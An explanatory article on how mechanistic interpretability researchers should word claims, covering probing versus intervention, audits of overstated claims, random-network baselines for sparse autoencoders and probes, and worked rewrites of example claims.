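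Every inference about a network's internals depends on the method of measurement. Researchers who ignore this may mistake a product of the method for a property of the network. For example, a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model's computation. Patching results also vary with the replacement input and the measure of success, so both belong in the claim.

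Researchers should also treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. Otherwise they may assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their tool found something. Neuroscientists could still decode task variables from the prefrontal cortex after excluding every individually selective neuron. Someone who finds a neuron for sentiment should likewise check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information.

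A network can represent information without using it, so "we can decode it" does not imply "the model relies on it". In the human brain, for example, scientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and find the expected change downstream.

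Even then, the researcher has shown that the component matters causally, but not what role it plays. If removing an attention head makes a model worse at judging reviews, the head might detect negation, or it might copy adjectives to the end of the text. Only the first account predicts that, without the head, the model will misjudge "not good" but still handle "good". Under the standard applied in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), researchers need a matched intervention before they say what a head means, even if the head is important to a behaviour, it carries decodable information, and the damage from removing it is reversible.

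Knowing the role of each part doesn't reveal how the parts are organised. A head that detects negation and a head that detects praise might work in sequence, or each might back up the other. Hu and colleagues recommend perturbing the heads in combinations that would distinguish these arrangements. This prevents researchers from presenting a list of parts as a mechanism.

The remaining principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. This helps researchers avoid mistaking the details of one network for the explanation. For instance, a different head might detect negation after retraining. Such a result can also send the researcher back to choose a different unit, so Hu and colleagues describe the principles as a cycle rather than a checklist. The principles help researchers identify the next question more than they help them judge how much evidence would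 answer it.

### Do papers claim more than they show?

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Of the 185 they scored, 99 (53.5%) used language from a higher rung than the method could support. The gap was one rung in 76 claims, for example when authors patched some activations and wrote that they had found "the circuit". It was two rungs in the other 23, for example when authors trained a classifier and wrote that the model "encodes" something. Overstatement was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

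The exact percentage isn't reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main classification under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated it with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the most common verbs. Its codebook classifies "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, some of the 99 claims would match their evidence.

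Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they read had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as enough to support the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one.

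Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. This would help in the sentiment example, where the hidden assumption is that sentiment and genre vary separately.

Both audits measured what authors wrote, not whether readers were misled. The standard methods provide more direct evidence that ordinary wording can be wrong, because they produce results that seem to support it even when a network has learned nothing.

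### Meaningful features in networks that never learned

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: one in which all the weights were random, one that kept the trained token vectors, and one that used the weights from before training began. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained models with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

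The test used 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model described when each feature was active, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the words that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model.

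A feature's label can mislead. A language model described one feature from a fully random network as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The feature's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it was actually responding to the token "Stark". An autoencoder can find such a feature because even a random network gives the same token a consistent vector.

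Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in random models, which stayed tied to one or a few. They therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The average score didn't capture this difference in variety, so it can't on its own justify writing that a model has learned a concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its directions move only about 37 degrees from where they started. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's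 own features. The result doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because a direction that can move 37 degrees can still learn something, and the rest of the autoencoder could adapt to it.

### Testing against random copies

The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance.

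Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for interpretability. Apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights, and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. Then

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random computation rarely produces a result this good. The experiments used simple classifiers and 20 random copies for each task.

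The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. Every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The copies probably did well because their activations still depend on the words in the sentence, and a classifier can learn that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment. On 500 sentences labelled with parts of speech, the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

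Another task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the copies kept the trained token vectors and only the later computation was random, which tests what the layers add to the information already in the vectors. The trained model's last layers beat the copies by about 25 standard deviations, so they had learned something about location.

The negative result for sentiment is less conclusive than it sounds. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one copy matches the trained model, p rises to 0.095 and the layer fails. The salmon example shows why testing all 12 of BERT's layers calls for a correction, which would require at least 239 copies under the simplest method. Researchers who use this test should therefore report how far apart the scores were as well as whether the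 result was significant.

A random copy is also a low standard, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Outperforming it shows that training changed what a classifier can decode, but not that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues recommend that such studies also include control tasks, keep the classifier as simple as possible, repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data, and follow up with an intervention.

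### Three sentences rewritten

"This is the honesty feature" usually rests on a steering experiment. With invented numbers, a version that the experiment could support is:

> Adding this direction to the activations after layer 20 made the model admit a mistake in 65% of its answers, up from 40%, on 500 English questions about its earlier coding work. The honest examples used to find the direction were also more formal than the dishonest ones, so the direction may track formality. The effect disappeared when the model was playing a character.

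The rewritten claim identifies the unit (a direction after layer 20), the intervention, the behaviour, the range of inputs and a known failure. It drops "the" because other directions might work as well. It also drops "honesty" because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, such a label depends on the examples used for contrast. To justify restoring that word, the researchers could use examples in which honesty and formality vary separately. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that a description should hold up on new contrasts and distinguish a feature from its neighbours. For a claim about control, it also requires a fair baseline, so the researchers should report whether asking the model to be honest also raises the share to 65%.

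"This circuit computes the answer" could describe the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The experiments support something like this:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads preserved 87% of the average preference for the correct name when every other head's output was replaced with its average over similar sentences. The test used sentences from 15 templates and left the feed-forward blocks in place. The percentage varies widely with the sentence and the replacement method, and other circuits may do equally well.

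This wording means only that the heads were enough under the stated conditions. Showing that the model needs them takes a separate test, and self-repair can make that test hard to interpret. In work that Lin and Liu describe, patching the apparently correct direction produced the expected change in behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. A successful patch therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched direction.

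"The model represents sentiment here" sounds the most modest of the three but can have the least behind it. For BERT, Méloux and colleagues' results support this version:

> A linear classifier decoded the sentiment of IMDb sentences from BERT's average activations in this layer more accurately than chance, but not significantly more accurately than it did from the activations of 20 copies of BERT with random weights. The study included no intervention, so it doesn't show whether BERT uses this information in any behaviour.

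These versions are too long to repeat throughout a paper, so authors can state the full claim once and then use a short name for the unit, such as "the honesty direction", as long as they don't treat the name as evidence for a further claim. Joshi and colleagues accept that "the circuit" is often just a name for the circuit the authors found. But someone who reads only the abstract can't know this, so the full version should appear there.

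### Is it enough that a method works?

A pragmatist might consider all this unnecessary. If a steering vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it is useful whether or not it corresponds to a variable the model uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges its methods by success on practical tasks, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge impressive successes of this kind. Chess grandmasters, for example, have improved by studying concepts extracted from a chess program.

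They reply that success on a test doesn't show when the method will stop working. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers trained on activations can fail on unfamiliar data. In the film example, a vector that tracks genre would pass as a sentiment vector in every test on comedies and horror films. Someone who has written down the equivalence class knows to try a positive review of a horror film, which someone who has recorded only the success rate would have no particular reason to try.

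The reply is most persuasive when nobody can test the method under the conditions that matter. A company that sorts the same kind of film reviews every day can check a sample each week, so it loses little by not knowing why the method works. But a developer who wants to prevent a rare and disastrous failure can't wait for a sample of failures. Even so, identifying a feature doesn't guarantee that a method will work under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues accept that a uniquely recovered feature might play no part in the model's computation.

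Méloux and colleagues side with the pragmatists about goals but want the same rigour about claims. On their account, a researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation to allow and a way to measure errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

risk(e) = average over questions q of the error in e's answer to q

If two explanations tie, the researcher should report both, or a range, because they may give different answers to a new question.

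A researcher can claim that a vector is useful without claiming to have found a mechanism. For example, "This vector raised refusals from 60% to 90% on 1,000 requests for help with hacking, all in English" is a good claim because it includes both the size of the effect and the kind of requests tested. A reader who wants to use the vector on requests in Turkish then has reason to test it on them first.
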